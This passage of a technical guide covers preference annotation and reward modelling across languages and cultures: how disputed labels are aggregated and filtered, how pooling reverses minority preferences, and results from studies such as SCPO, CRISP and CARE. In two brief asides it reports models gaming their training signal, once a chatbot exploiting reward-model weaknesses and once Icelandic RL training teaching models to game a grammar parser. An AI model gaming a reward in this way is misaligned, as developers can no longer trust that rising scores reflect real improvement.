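| Discussion | One agreed label, or no agreement | It takes time, and confident people may prevail |
| Full distribution of labels | 42% abusive | The percentage depends on who took part |
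| Separate labels by group | Students: 1 of 8 abusive; older people: 4 of 4 | Each sample is small, and someone has to define the groups |

A majority vote is cheap, but here, as in a pooled vote across languages, the outcome depends on whom the project recruited.

A lead can decide quickly and consistently, and is well placed to notice when an annotator has misunderstood the instructions. Leads are less reliable on matters of taste, since one who grew up in the city may see nothing wrong with a joke that other speakers object to. It's safer for leads to correct only mistakes, give a written reason for each change, and leave differences of opinion to the annotators.

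Discussion among annotators helps most when one of them has missed a joke or the guideline doesn't cover the case. It works less well when annotators differ in status, since students may be reluctant to contradict their elders. Annotators should therefore record their votes before they talk, so that project staff can see who changed their mind.

Keeping the full distribution preserves the disagreement, but the 42% doesn't describe Urdu speakers in general. If the annotators had been four students and eight older people, with opinion divided the same way within each group, it would have been 71%. Models also make limited use of the distribution. When Bazaid and Zubiaga trained classifiers on the share of annotators who called a comment sexist, the predictions mostly moved closer to the annotators' judgments on disputed comments and further from them on unanimous ones. None of the classifiers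 could reliably predict which comments people would dispute.

Separate labels make sense when groups differ consistently, as with *aboki*, but using them takes many more people. Awal's 66 contributors, spread over five dialect labels, would average about 13 per label. In a small language, publishing a rater's village, age and sex could also identify them.

Whichever method they use, projects should keep the individual votes, because a developer can later calculate a majority or group label from them but can't recover them from a single label. The *AfriHate* team released its individual labels partly for this reason.

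The final rule can also depend on what is at stake. For a chatbot's own jokes, a strong objection from either group could be enough to rule out a word, because the user loses little if the chatbot uses another one. The same rule would be dangerous for deciding which questions the chatbot may answer, because any group could then veto a topic it disliked.

### Deleting the disputed items

Some projects delete disputed items instead of resolving the disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* rates each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The team keeps the three ratings that are closest together and drops the pair if those three differ by more than two points. Otherwise, it averages them and rounds the result. Pairs that round to zero stay in the published dataset, but the team doesn't train reward models on them.

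Suppose five Urdu speakers rate a pair −3, −3, 2, 2 and 3. The three ratings closest to each other are 2, 2 and 3, which average to 2 after rounding. The pair passes the filter as a clear win for the second answer, although two of the five speakers thought that answer was much worse.

Filtering also raises the agreement score. After filtering, the multilingual part of the dataset scores 0.857 on a weighted kappa, another chance-corrected measure. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report agreement at each stage of filtering for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an earlier English dataset built with nearly the same method. Agreement was 0.489 in the raw ratings, 0.843 after the team removed outlying ratings and widely split pairs, and 0.878 after it also removed the zeros. These steps cut about three in ten pairs from the training data. The last figure is therefore a poor measure of how much the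 annotators originally agreed.

Deleting conflicting ratings is right when people have misread a task or missed a mistake in an answer, but most disagreements seem to have other causes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual ratings behind two English datasets, including ratings that earlier filtering had removed. They found that over 75% of disagreements involved things like an answer's length or complexity, or a prompt that people could reasonably read in different ways. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements they examined in one dataset and 24% in the other.

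They also found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when people had disagreed as when they had agreed. This happened even when the team trained a model on every individual vote. Deleting the disputed pairs would not fix this, because users will still ask questions that people disagree about.

In a multilingual dataset, deleting outlying ratings may also affect some regions more than others. *HelpSteer3-Preference* did not distinguish Simplified from Traditional Chinese when selecting prompts. Of its multilingual annotators, 12.9% were in mainland China, 6% in Taiwan and 2.5% in Hong Kong. If three mainland annotators and one from Taiwan judged a pair and disagreed about its wording, the filter could discard the Taiwanese rating as an outlier.

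The filter may still improve the data for questions with a right answer. Reward models trained on the dataset scored about ten percentage points higher than earlier ones on two benchmarks. But those benchmarks mostly test whether a model can tell correct answers from faulty ones, so they are a poor measure of what is lost through deletion in matters of taste or offence.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes nearly the opposite filter. It keeps a minority group's preference pairs only where they conflict with a general reward model's rankings, which leaves between a third and a half of the data. The remaining pairs contain information about the group's preferences that the general model lacks. They probably also include a larger share of labelling mistakes, since a mistaken label is likely to conflict with the model's rankings too.

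A project can separate mistakes from real disagreement by giving a sample of disputed pairs to new annotators from the same groups. Careless errors should mostly disappear the second time. If the groups split the same way again, the project should keep the pair and record the split.

### The same score in different languages

Agreement within each language doesn't make scores comparable between languages. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators working in English often called one answer "better", while those on the multilingual part more often chose "slightly better" or gave opposing ratings that cancelled out. The team suggests that the different companies managing the two groups may have trained them differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the answers really were closer in quality.

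The difference affects training because the team's method weights each pair by the strength of the preference, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. If the multilingual annotators were simply more cautious, their languages have less influence on the reward model for no good reason.

Ratings of single answers are even harder to compare. Suppose people rate a chatbot from 1 to 5, and it averages 4.2 in English and 3.4 in Urdu. The Urdu raters may be stricter, or the Urdu answers may be worse. A developer who assumes strictness might rescale both languages to an average of 3.8. If the Urdu answers are in fact worse, rescaling hides the gap and the chatbot doesn't get fixed. Preference pairs avoid part of this problem, because a strict rater is strict about both answers and can still say which is better.

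The developer could also use shared test items here, by preparing 50 answers in each language with matching faults, such as a wrong date, a missing step or a broken sentence. If English raters give these an average of 4.0 and Urdu raters 3.7, strictness accounts for about 0.3 points of the original 0.8-point gap. The remaining 0.5 is probably a real difference in quality, if the Urdu raters are as strict with other answers as with these.

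This works for faults that people can match across languages. Politeness can't be matched that way, so politeness scores are better left as they are and used only to compare chatbots within one language.

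## Training reward models that take language into account

Urdu speakers can write good guidelines and settle their disputes carefully but still have little effect on the chatbot. The reward model learns from everyone's labels together, so the Urdu speakers' influence depends on whether the model can distinguish labels by source and how much weight their labels get in training.

### How pooling reverses a smaller group's preference

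Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), into a probability:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This is another way of writing the 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) given earlier, where d is A's lead in score.

Suppose 90% of the labels for a pair of answers come from a group that prefers answer A with probability 0.8, and 10% come from a group that prefers it with probability 0.2. A reward model that can't distinguish the groups fits the average, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

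| Labels used | Probability that A wins | A's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group only | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Smaller group only | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Both groups pooled | 0.74 | 1.05 |

The pooled model slightly understates the larger group's preference and reverses the smaller group's. A chatbot that learns from these scores will tend to favour A for everyone, although four in five members of the smaller group prefer B.

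Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't given to the model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that, with unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average probability of beating the other available answers. A developer who pools labels is therefore using a voting rule, probably without meaning to.

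This rule doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Suppose nine raters think a joking reply is slightly better than a plain one, a gain of one point each, and a tenth rater feels deeply insulted by it, a loss of 20 points. The joking reply wins 90% of the comparisons, even though it leaves the group worse off by an average of 1.1 points per person.

The ranking can also depend on which answers the developer generated. Suppose three raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by three votes to two, but B beats C every time, while A beats C only 60% of the time. On average, B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so the reward model scores B higher. Without C in the data, it would have scored A higher.

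Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tried this on a dataset that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, and the ranges showed where the two aims conflicted. A wide range could warn a developer that people disagree about an answer, but it wouldn't identify the groups or let one score serve them all. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that training with a single reward model can't align a chatbot with both a majority and a minority whose preferences differ.

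### When the language of the prompt is not enough

The 0.74 example leaves out the prompt. A shared model can usually tell the language from the prompt, so it can learn to score the same insult differently in Urdu and English. *CroCo* (2026) tested how much the prompt's language matters by training on pairs of answers that could be in different languages. Overall, training worked best when the prompt was in the language of the preferred answer. Developers should therefore keep each answer with its original prompt.

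Training a reward model on text in its original language doesn't help if the labels were based on English translations. The model would be given the Urdu insult from the earlier example with the label "mild" and wrongly learn that the insult is mild in Urdu.

A reward model may also fail to learn preferences specific to a language because it has too little data in that language. Only 2.1% of the 8,063 pairs in the multilingual part of *HelpSteer3-Preference* are Indonesian, which leaves about 170 pairs for learning how Indonesian preferences differ from those in some 32,000 English pairs. A model can easily reduce its total error by improving slightly on English without learning whatever is peculiar to Indonesian.

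Communities that share a language are the hardest case, because the text may not show which community an annotator belongs to. For example, the Nigerian word *aboki* is friendly in the north but can be an insult in the south, so the annotator's region is hidden context unless the prompt gives a clue to it.

Pooling data across languages can make a reward model worse even when the disagreement between annotators isn't cultural. *HelpSteer3-Preference* trained one reward model on English pairs, one on multilingual pairs and one on all the data, then tested them on RM-Bench, an English benchmark. They scored 79.9%, 82.4% and 78.5% respectively, so the model trained on the most data did worst. The paper's explanation is that the models learned different style preferences from the two sets of labels. When the wrong answer was longer than the right one, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6%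 to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. This may be partly because different companies managed the two groups of annotators.

Pooling did less harm to models that write a critique before giving a score. Trained on all the data, such a model scored 82.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 82.8% for its English-only version and 84.2% for its multilingual version. But it needs over 100 times as much computation per score, a serious drawback because training a chatbot requires a very large number of scores.

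### Five designs

A developer can respond to these problems by changing the model, the training data or the weight of each pair.

| Design | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | Pairs in all languages | Small groups lose to large ones when their data are thin or their text looks the same |
| One model per language | Many pairs in every language | Copies a few annotators' habits and loses general skills |
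| Shared model with the language or community as an input | Pairs marked by community, ideally with several communities judging the same answers | Ignores the input or applies a stereotype |
| Shared model with small add-ons | A good shared model and a moderate number of pairs per language | Add-ons copy annotators' habits, and there are many to maintain |
| Reweighted training | A group label or reference score for each pair | Magnifies mistakes or discounts real disagreement |

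The third design is a language-conditioned reward model in the strict sense. The extra input can be as simple as a line naming "Urdu speakers in Pakistan". In the 0.74 example, the model could score A 1.39 higher than the other answer for one group and 1.39 lower for the other group. But if the community rarely changes the label in the training data, the model can predict the labels almost as well without using that line. It learns most from answers that several communities have judged differently, and few datasets have several communities judge the same answers. Zhang and colleagues had at least ten people judge each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, and describe it as the first preference dataset with this feature.

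Add-ons usually rely on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the shared model and trains a small correction to it. A 4,096-by-4,096 table holds about 16.8 million weights. LoRA can correct it with the product of two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, which together hold 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. With fewer weights to fit, training needs less data. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) compared one LoRA correction for all annotators, a separate one for each annotator, and corrections with both shared and personal parts. One mixed version froze the first 70% of the reward model's layers and personalised the rest. The paper reports good results for the mixed approach. It studied individuals, but the same structure could work for a language community, which would normally supply more data than one person.

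Reweighting the labels can't satisfy both groups on its own. Suppose the developer counts each of the smaller group's labels nine times, so that both groups have equal influence. The pooled probability becomes (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5, so the model scores A and B equally, which suits neither group. Extra weight helps only if the model is also given the group as an input. It also makes each of the smaller group's labelling mistakes count nine times.

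### How well English preferences transfer

Training a separate reward model for each language would avoid most of this pooling. The strongest argument against separate models is that reward models trained on English preferences often score responses in other languages well, sometimes better than models trained in those languages.

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on human ratings in one language and used it to improve a language model's output in another. The ratings covered summaries in six languages, including Turkish and Vietnamese, and chatbot conversations in English, Spanish and Russian. Native or advanced speakers compared the results with the original model's output and, in the best cases, preferred the improved version more than 70% of the time. English was most often the best source language.

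A reward model trained in another language sometimes did better than one trained in the chatbot's own language. The team suspects that reward models pick up accidental patterns, for example that answers containing a certain word tend to win. A chatbot writing in the same language as the reward model can exploit the pattern by using that word, while one writing in another language rarely does. The evidence for this is thin, because word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores for text in its own language and nearly as much, 63%, for text in another.

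The study also compared transfer with machine-translating the training data into the target language and training a new reward model on it. Transfer did slightly better, with an average win rate of 58.8% against 57.5%. Wu and colleagues assume that a good English answer is still good in Spanish, but concede that this may not hold where culture matters more. The assumption is safe for summaries, which people judge largely on accuracy and clarity.

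Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, report a clearer advantage for English. They gathered 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, trained a reward model on each version, and tested it on a translated benchmark. These results are for the models they built on Llama 3.2.

| Test language | Model trained in that language | Model trained in English | English model's gain in chat | English model's gain in reasoning |
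|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | +7.2 | +6.9 |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | +7.6 | +9.4 |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | +0.2 | +12.9 |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | −14.0 | +26.7 |

The first two columns average four categories. In Chinese, the English model leads only because of the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and programming. Averaged over the other three categories, the Chinese model scores 69.9% and the English model 67.1%. The lead also reverses without reasoning in a second set of models, built on Qwen 2.5. Hong and colleagues think the English models generally do better because English training disrupts the underlying multilingual model less, so it keeps more of its existing skills.

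Both the training pairs and the test were translated from English, and the English labels were carried over. The Korean model therefore learned English-language judgements from text that contained translation errors, and unsurprisingly the original English data worked better. The study is good evidence against treating a translated English dataset as Korean feedback, but it can't show whether Korean speakers' own labels would have helped, because nobody asked them which answers they preferred.

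Reward models trained only on English data can make many mistakes in other languages. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), such models chose the preferred answer in 57% to 68% of translated Korean, Thai and Chinese pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Translating answers into English before scoring them, a form of pivot translation with a machine as the rater, seems to make the scores worse. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derived scores from an English-trained chatbot and compared the resulting choices with GPT-4o's in Spanish, Russian, German and French. Agreement was 54% to 57% when the system scored the original prompt and answer, but only 46% to 48%, no better than chance, when it translated the answer first. The best method, at 61% to 69%, kept the answer in its own language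 and replaced only the prompt with its English version. On average, it slightly beat a reward model trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena. The samples were small, about 100 pairs per language, and the judge was another AI model.

Native Indonesian speakers rated answers for the INDOPREF dataset. *mR3* reports that its own reward model, trained on 72 languages, agreed with the Indonesian labels 74.1% of the time, compared with 72.7% for an English-only counterpart and 73.2% for the base model of the same size before any reward training. Multilingual data helped only slightly in this case, and it did not always help. The multilingual version of a reward model from the *HelpSteer3-Preference* project scored 68.4%, while the English version scored 69.6%.

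Transfer between languages also weakens for languages with less data. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found that most of the improvement from training in one language carried over to others, but less carried over to Swahili and Telugu, where training in the language itself helped more. The paper studied GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, rather than reward models trained on preferences.

These results favour starting from a strong shared model and using the speakers' labels to correct it where local judgements differ. A team with 2,000 Urdu pairs should use most of them on insults, forms of address and advice about family life, where English labels are least likely to be right, rather than on teaching the model to recognise wrong sums.

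### Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* presents a method, SCPO, that follows this strategy. It starts from a general-purpose reward model, called the global model, and fine-tunes a copy for each country on a filtered set of that country's preference pairs. The filter keeps a pair only if the global model assigns the annotator's choice a probability below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the pairs where the global model disagrees with the annotator. The tuned version uses 0.7, which also admits weak agreements and keeps about 58% of the data.

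Each remaining pair then gets a weight:

weight = min(exp((r_glo(chosen) − r_glo(rejected)) / β), 1)

Here r_glo is the global model's score, "chosen" is the answer the country's annotator preferred, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, the weights are as follows.

| Global score of the chosen answer minus the rejected one | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 or more | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.61 |
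| −1 | 0.37 |
| −2 | 0.14 |
| −4 | 0.02 |

A pair on which the global model disagrees by two points gets about a seventh of the weight of a tie. The filter removes pairs on which the global model clearly agrees, and the weighting reduces the influence of those on which it strongly disagrees, so training concentrates on pairs the global model scores nearly equally.

The team tested SCPO on PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot answers, often on controversial subjects. The team excluded the United States and Britain because it took them to represent majority opinion. These are the accuracies for a small reward model from OpenAssistant.

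| Country | Global model, all pairs | Ordinary fine-tuning, all pairs | Tuned SCPO, all pairs | Tuned SCPO, pairs where the country and global model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 59.9% | 28.1% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% | 27.4% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 62.3% | 28.8% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% | 22.7% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 40.7% |
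| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 25.4% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 66.1% | 27.7% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% | 28.7% |

SCPO gains 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning on average, but does slightly worse in Chile and New Zealand. Some of the country figures may come from very few people, because a country needed only a little over 20 respondents to qualify and the team set aside 15% of them for testing. The gain almost vanished on Tülu 3, a newer and stronger reward model. The best version of SCPO averaged 63.0%, against 62.9% for ordinary fine-tuning and 62.6% for no fine-tuning.

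The team also compared reward scores with national survey answers on a similarity scale where 100 is a perfect match. SCPO raised the average from 83.0 to 89.7. That test covered only four countries, chosen because SCPO had already done well there.

### A dominant standard by another route?

The last column of the results shows how often each country's tuned model matched that country's annotators when they disagreed with the global model. The Chilean model did so 28% of the time. The average across countries was 28.7%, barely above the 27.4% from ordinary fine-tuning, so the tuned models still matched the global model in about seven of ten disagreements.

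The team presents this as deliberate. A very high score on disputed pairs can mean that a model has learned extreme opinions at the expense of everything else. Filtering without weighting, for example, reached 63.0% on disputed pairs but only 46.9% overall, which is worse than guessing. The team argues that a small disagreement probably reflects a subtle cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to be a mistake. It also wants to keep harmful content from entering the model in the name of representation. It says the global model is a point of reference and need not be correct.

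PRISM offers some support for this argument. Only one person rated each prompt, so the team could not catch errors by comparing ratings. The annotators disagreed with the global model on about two pairs in five, which seems too many for cultural differences alone to explain. Some of the most extreme answers were plainly faulty, including one about slicing a cheesecake that ended in stray computer code.

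But the formula doesn't distinguish mistakes from firmly held norms, and sometimes the global model is wrong. When a Canadian asked how to start learning Japanese in old age, the annotator preferred an answer that responded to the question. The global model scored another text 6.25 points higher, though it began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language" and reads like another learner's message. With β = 1, the annotator's sensible choice would get a weight of 0.002.

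The same could happen with an Urdu insult. Suppose the global model learned mostly from English and favors the livelier reply, which calls someone a dog. The more strongly it favors that reply, the less weight SCPO gives the Urdu speakers' objection, so SCPO would discount the correction that the project recruited them to make. In that respect SCPO does restore a dominant standard, although a weaker one than using the global model unchanged.

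A project with several annotators per pair can instead give full weight to any label that most of them confirm, however strongly the global model disagrees. Otherwise, β controls how much disagreement with the global model is allowed. In the paper's tests, raising β from 1 to 4 increased accuracy on disputed pairs from 29.0% to 37.9% but lowered overall accuracy from 63.7% to 60.6%. Speakers should help choose β, since it affects their influence as much as any rule in the guidelines.

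SCPO also distinguishes people by country, not by language. All its training data are in English, including the data from Chile, Mexico and Israel, and the paper warns against assuming that the results hold for Spanish or Hebrew. People in Mexico who chat with an AI in English may well differ from those who don't.

The answers in PRISM may limit the method further, because no weighting scheme can recover a preference that none of the available answers expresses. Zhang and colleagues used PRISM's prompts and original answers to train models towards traditional, secular or other values, with an AI judge choosing the answer closest to each value. The fine-tuned models were little better than chance at expressing the intended value, because the answers differed too little for the models to learn it. When the team used answers generated to represent diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the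 originals about 70% to 90% of the time.

### Giving the model a culture or a rubric

Two recent systems tell the reward model what standard to apply. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) give it a culture along with a social situation, a question and an answer. They had AI agents turn 1,636 cultural norms from existing datasets into 4,192 questions covering 19 cultures. The situation only implies the norm, so the model has to work out what is appropriate.

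*CRISP* tested its reward model by having it pick the best of 16 answers. On a five-point scale of cultural appropriateness, its picks averaged 3.92, compared with 3.60 for random choice and 3.83 for a general reward model more than 17 times its size. On a separate benchmark, the general reward models all did worse than random choice, while *CRISP*'s did better. These results suggest that a small model trained on relevant data can beat a large general one. This fits the finding in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) that reward models' performance varies considerably by language and cultural domain.

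However, the team built the preference pairs from an automatic evaluator's scores, not from a community's choices. The same kind of evaluator also scored the five-point test, so part of the gain may come from learning what the evaluator scores highly. Human annotators agreed with it about as well as with one another, but they too were judging a model's answers to AI-written situations. *CRISP* shows how to use a culture as an input but leaves open who defines that culture.

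*mR3* takes a task, one or more answers and a rubric (a written set of criteria), then writes out its reasoning and a score. Urdu speakers could in principle give it their adapted guideline, which lists "dog" among the strong insults, and change that rule later without retraining the model. This is the most direct link between guideline adaptation and training, and it works for two communities that share a language, since each can supply its own rubric.

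The training data don't really test that ability. Where a dataset had no rubric, GPT-4.1 wrote one in English. The team also kept only examples that a larger AI model judged correctly in all three language settings, which varied whether the instructions and reasoning were in English or the answer's own language. This made the comparison between settings fair, but it may have removed cases where the verdict depends on the language someone reads them in.

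*mR3* still performed best with instructions and reasoning in English. Training narrowed the gap, and reasoning in the target language improved the most. Native speakers of 12 languages rated that reasoning 2.78 out of 3 for factual accuracy, compared with 2.06 for the base model's. A developer may accept slightly lower accuracy so that an Urdu language lead can read and correct the model's reasoning.

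### Which community's standard applies

Language is a convenient input because the system can detect it, but it is a poor substitute for culture. Spanish speakers in Chile and Mexico may disagree about what is polite. An Indian user may write to a chatbot in Hindi at home and English at work without changing values. Country is a rough guide too, because a single reward model for India would conflict with the values of many Indians. In all five countries that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of secular or traditional values with an emphasis on self-expression or security.

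The safest source of information is the user, who can state a preference or choose a setting. The organisation running the chatbot may also know its audience, as a clinic in Kano would. Dialect and context provide weaker clues. The system should not guess someone's religion or ethnicity from a name, because the guess will often be wrong and the user may not want to disclose either. The language of the conversation can be a default that users can change.

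When the system is unsure which community a user belongs to, it can weight each community's preferences by the probability that the user belongs to it. Suppose 60% of one community prefers a joking reply to a plain one, but only 5% of another does. If the system is 70% sure that the user belongs to the first community, the chance that this user prefers the joke is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435. The plain reply is therefore the better choice, even though the user probably belongs to the first community. The system would have to be about 82% sure before the joke became the better choice, and more certain still if an insult does more harm than a dull answer.

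A community setting also needs limits, because anyone can claim to belong to a community with more permissive rules. The developer should apply the fixed core of the guidelines, such as the bans on threats and on attacks against a caste, separately from the local model's score. An answer that breaks a core rule then fails regardless of that score, and the choice of community affects only what the guidelines leave to local speakers.

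## Measuring what community data changes

A better reward model is useful only if it improves the chatbot trained with it. A chatbot can improve in different ways. It might write more natural Urdu. It might learn more about Pakistan, such as which family usually hosts which day of a wedding. Or it might make choices that Urdu speakers agree with, such as leaving out a joke that calls the user a dog. Data that helps with one of these may not help much with the others.

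### Better language

Developers can improve a chatbot's writing in many languages without asking any speakers which answers they prefer. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 other languages. Two Cohere models answered each prompt. Command, which works mainly in English, answered in English, and the researchers machine-translated its answers. Command R+ answered directly in the target language. Cohere's reward model then picked the better answer in each pair. It rejected the translated answer 91% of the time, so training on the pairs mostly taught the chatbot to avoid the stilted wording of translated text.

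The team trained Aya 23, the 23-language model, on several mixtures of this data and compared each resulting model with the original. The figures are averages over all 23 languages, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Languages in the training data | Prompts | Trained model wins | Original model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 50,000 | 46.4% | 38.9% |
| Five | 50,000 | 54.4% | 35.8% |
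| All 23 | 50,000 | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| All 23 | 230,000 | 53.4% | 37.0% |

With the same amount of data, training on five languages worked much better than training on English alone. It even helped in the 18 languages left out of the training data, where the trained model won 54.9% of comparisons. Using more than four times as many prompts didn't help further, possibly because the chatbot had started to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The table covers RLOO, a method in which the chatbot keeps writing new answers during training and the reward model scores them. The gains were smaller with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, but the extra data did help.

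No speakers supplied preferences or judged these results. GPT-4-Turbo picked the winners, on a test set whose creators had avoided questions about particular cultures or places. The study is good evidence that machine-made preferences can improve general answers in many languages, but it doesn't show whether they improve answers to cultural questions.

*SAGA* (2026) replaced preference labels with an automatic reward for Nordic languages. The reward combined a score from a parser, a program that analyses grammar, with a measure of vocabulary variety. The model trained only on pairs of its own answers whose rewards differed by a set amount. Native speakers and a separate parser confirmed the gains in fluency, and a model trained on Danish also became more fluent in Swedish. Checking the result took the speakers much less work than labelling the training data would have. The training method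 mattered, because online reinforcement learning on Icelandic taught models to game the parser.

There is also evidence that text by native speakers is better for training models than translated text. For *WangchanThaiInstruct* (Limkonchotiwat, Tuchinda and colleagues, 2025), Thai annotators used Thai websites to write questions and answers about law, medicine, finance and retail, and specialists checked the content. The team then trained models either on translated examples alone or on the same number of examples, half translated and half written by the Thai annotators. The mixture did better in 31 of 42 comparisons with Llama 3.1, 41 with Gemma 2 and 28 with SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asian languages.

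Some of that advantage comes from testing the models on material like their training data. Three of the seven measures used the dataset's own test questions, and the half-native mixture won on all of those. By subtraction, it won 13 of the other 24 comparisons with Llama, 23 with Gemma and only 10 with SEA-LION. The other tests were mostly translated and had little to do with Thai culture, so native text had less chance to help. *The Art of Asking* (2025) cites earlier work with a similar pattern, in which native examples helped most on tests that required free writing or that people had written in the target language. For developers without native examples, it suggests having a model rewrite translated prompts to sound more natural.

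Developers may need native speakers to measure whether a model has improved in a language, because AI judges can prefer a model that speakers rate lower. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared AI judges' scores for language quality in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, with native speakers' scores and found no significant correlation (0.162). The judges rated the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, slightly above a much larger Russian model, at 2.66 against 2.56. Speakers gave the GPT-2 model 2.33 and the Russian model 3.82.

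AI judges seem to do better in larger languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on about 100 pairs per language with those of one native speaker each in English, Korean and Chinese. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.66, 0.63 and 0.65, respectively. But agreement can be weak even in a large language such as Thai. Limkonchotiwat and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.13 between AI scores and Thai annotators' rankings. Their chosen judge, GPT-4.1, picked the annotators' favourite answer 48.7% of the time.

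### Cultural knowledge

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of native preferences on cultural questions. Its dataset has 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese and about 31,700 rated answers. Roughly two-thirds of the questions came from the volunteer-written Aya dataset. Native speakers had to search hard for them because much of Aya was general knowledge. Only 27% of its Chinese examples, 18% of its Japanese and 3% of its Arabic were about culture.

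The team filled some of the gaps with questions translated from English collections, and had international students write 646 new questions on manners and everyday life. The students looked for ideas in online posts about culture shock, since people rarely write down habits that everyone around them shares. Nine language models then answered the questions, and nine people (two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese) rated the answers from 1 to 10 for cultural fit. The best- and worst-rated answers to each question became a preference pair.

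Guo and colleagues trained four small models on these pairs and tested them on 150 other questions per culture. GPT-4o scored the answers out of 10 by comparing them with reference answers.

| Model | Chinese, before and after | Arabic, before and after | Japanese, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49, 6.89 | 5.33, 5.84 | 5.09, 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28, 7.61 | 4.61, 5.06 | 3.78, 3.97 |
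| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78, 4.88 | 3.30, 3.86 | 2.63, 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53, 3.61 | 2.11, 2.38 | 2.34, 2.35 |

Every average score rose, though Mistral's barely changed in Chinese and Japanese. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some cultural knowledge before preference training can help it. Mistral's results fit that conclusion, but Llama's do not, since it started almost as low in Chinese and gained the most of any model. A low starting score is therefore a poor reason to reject a model without first running a small trial.

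The paper's headline claim is that these preferences beat generic sets 3 to 17 times larger. Those sizes are right for Arabic and Japanese but not for Chinese, where CARE had 1,513 training questions, the two translated sets had 1,700 to 2,000 pairs each, and the third generic set had about 1,100 pairs. With DPO, CARE beat every generic set in ten of the twelve combinations of model and language. A translated set won narrowly for Llama in Arabic, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* won for Mistral in Chinese.

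CARE also had the advantage of covering the same subject as the test. Training on questions about Chinese festivals should improve a model's answers about Chinese festivals, whoever labels the data. The results for *HelpSteer3-Preference* support this explanation. People fluent in the language labelled that data too, but it covered general topics, and training on it lowered the cultural score in five of eight cases. Fluent speakers' labels on general questions apparently don't teach a model much about culture, so developers who want it to have cultural knowledge need to include questions about culture.

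The ratings were also more useful than good answers alone. When the team trained the models to imitate the answers in CARE, without comparing better and worse ones, scores fell in seven of twelve cases. This matters for projects like Aya, which collected only good answers.

A further experiment held the amount of data fixed and varied which cultures it covered. Llama got worse at questions about the local culture when it was trained only on pairs about foreign cultures. Adding local pairs raised its score from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic, and an even mix of local and foreign pairs did best. Communities could therefore benefit from pooling some of their data, as long as each also contributes its own.

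### What speakers know that is hard to find elsewhere

Preference data adds only modest knowledge compared with training on more text. Guo and colleagues also tested Swallow, a family of models given extra training on Japanese. The Swallow version of Llama scored 5.69 on the Japanese questions, about three points above ordinary Llama's 2.63, and training on CARE's preferences added about a third of a point, raising the score to 6.01. That put the small model ahead of an ordinary Llama with 70 billion parameters (5.82) but well behind the strongest models tested. GPT-4o scored 8.27 in Japanese without any training on CARE, although it was grading its own answers. The models that gained from CARE had at most 14 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how much the same data would add to a leading model of 2026.

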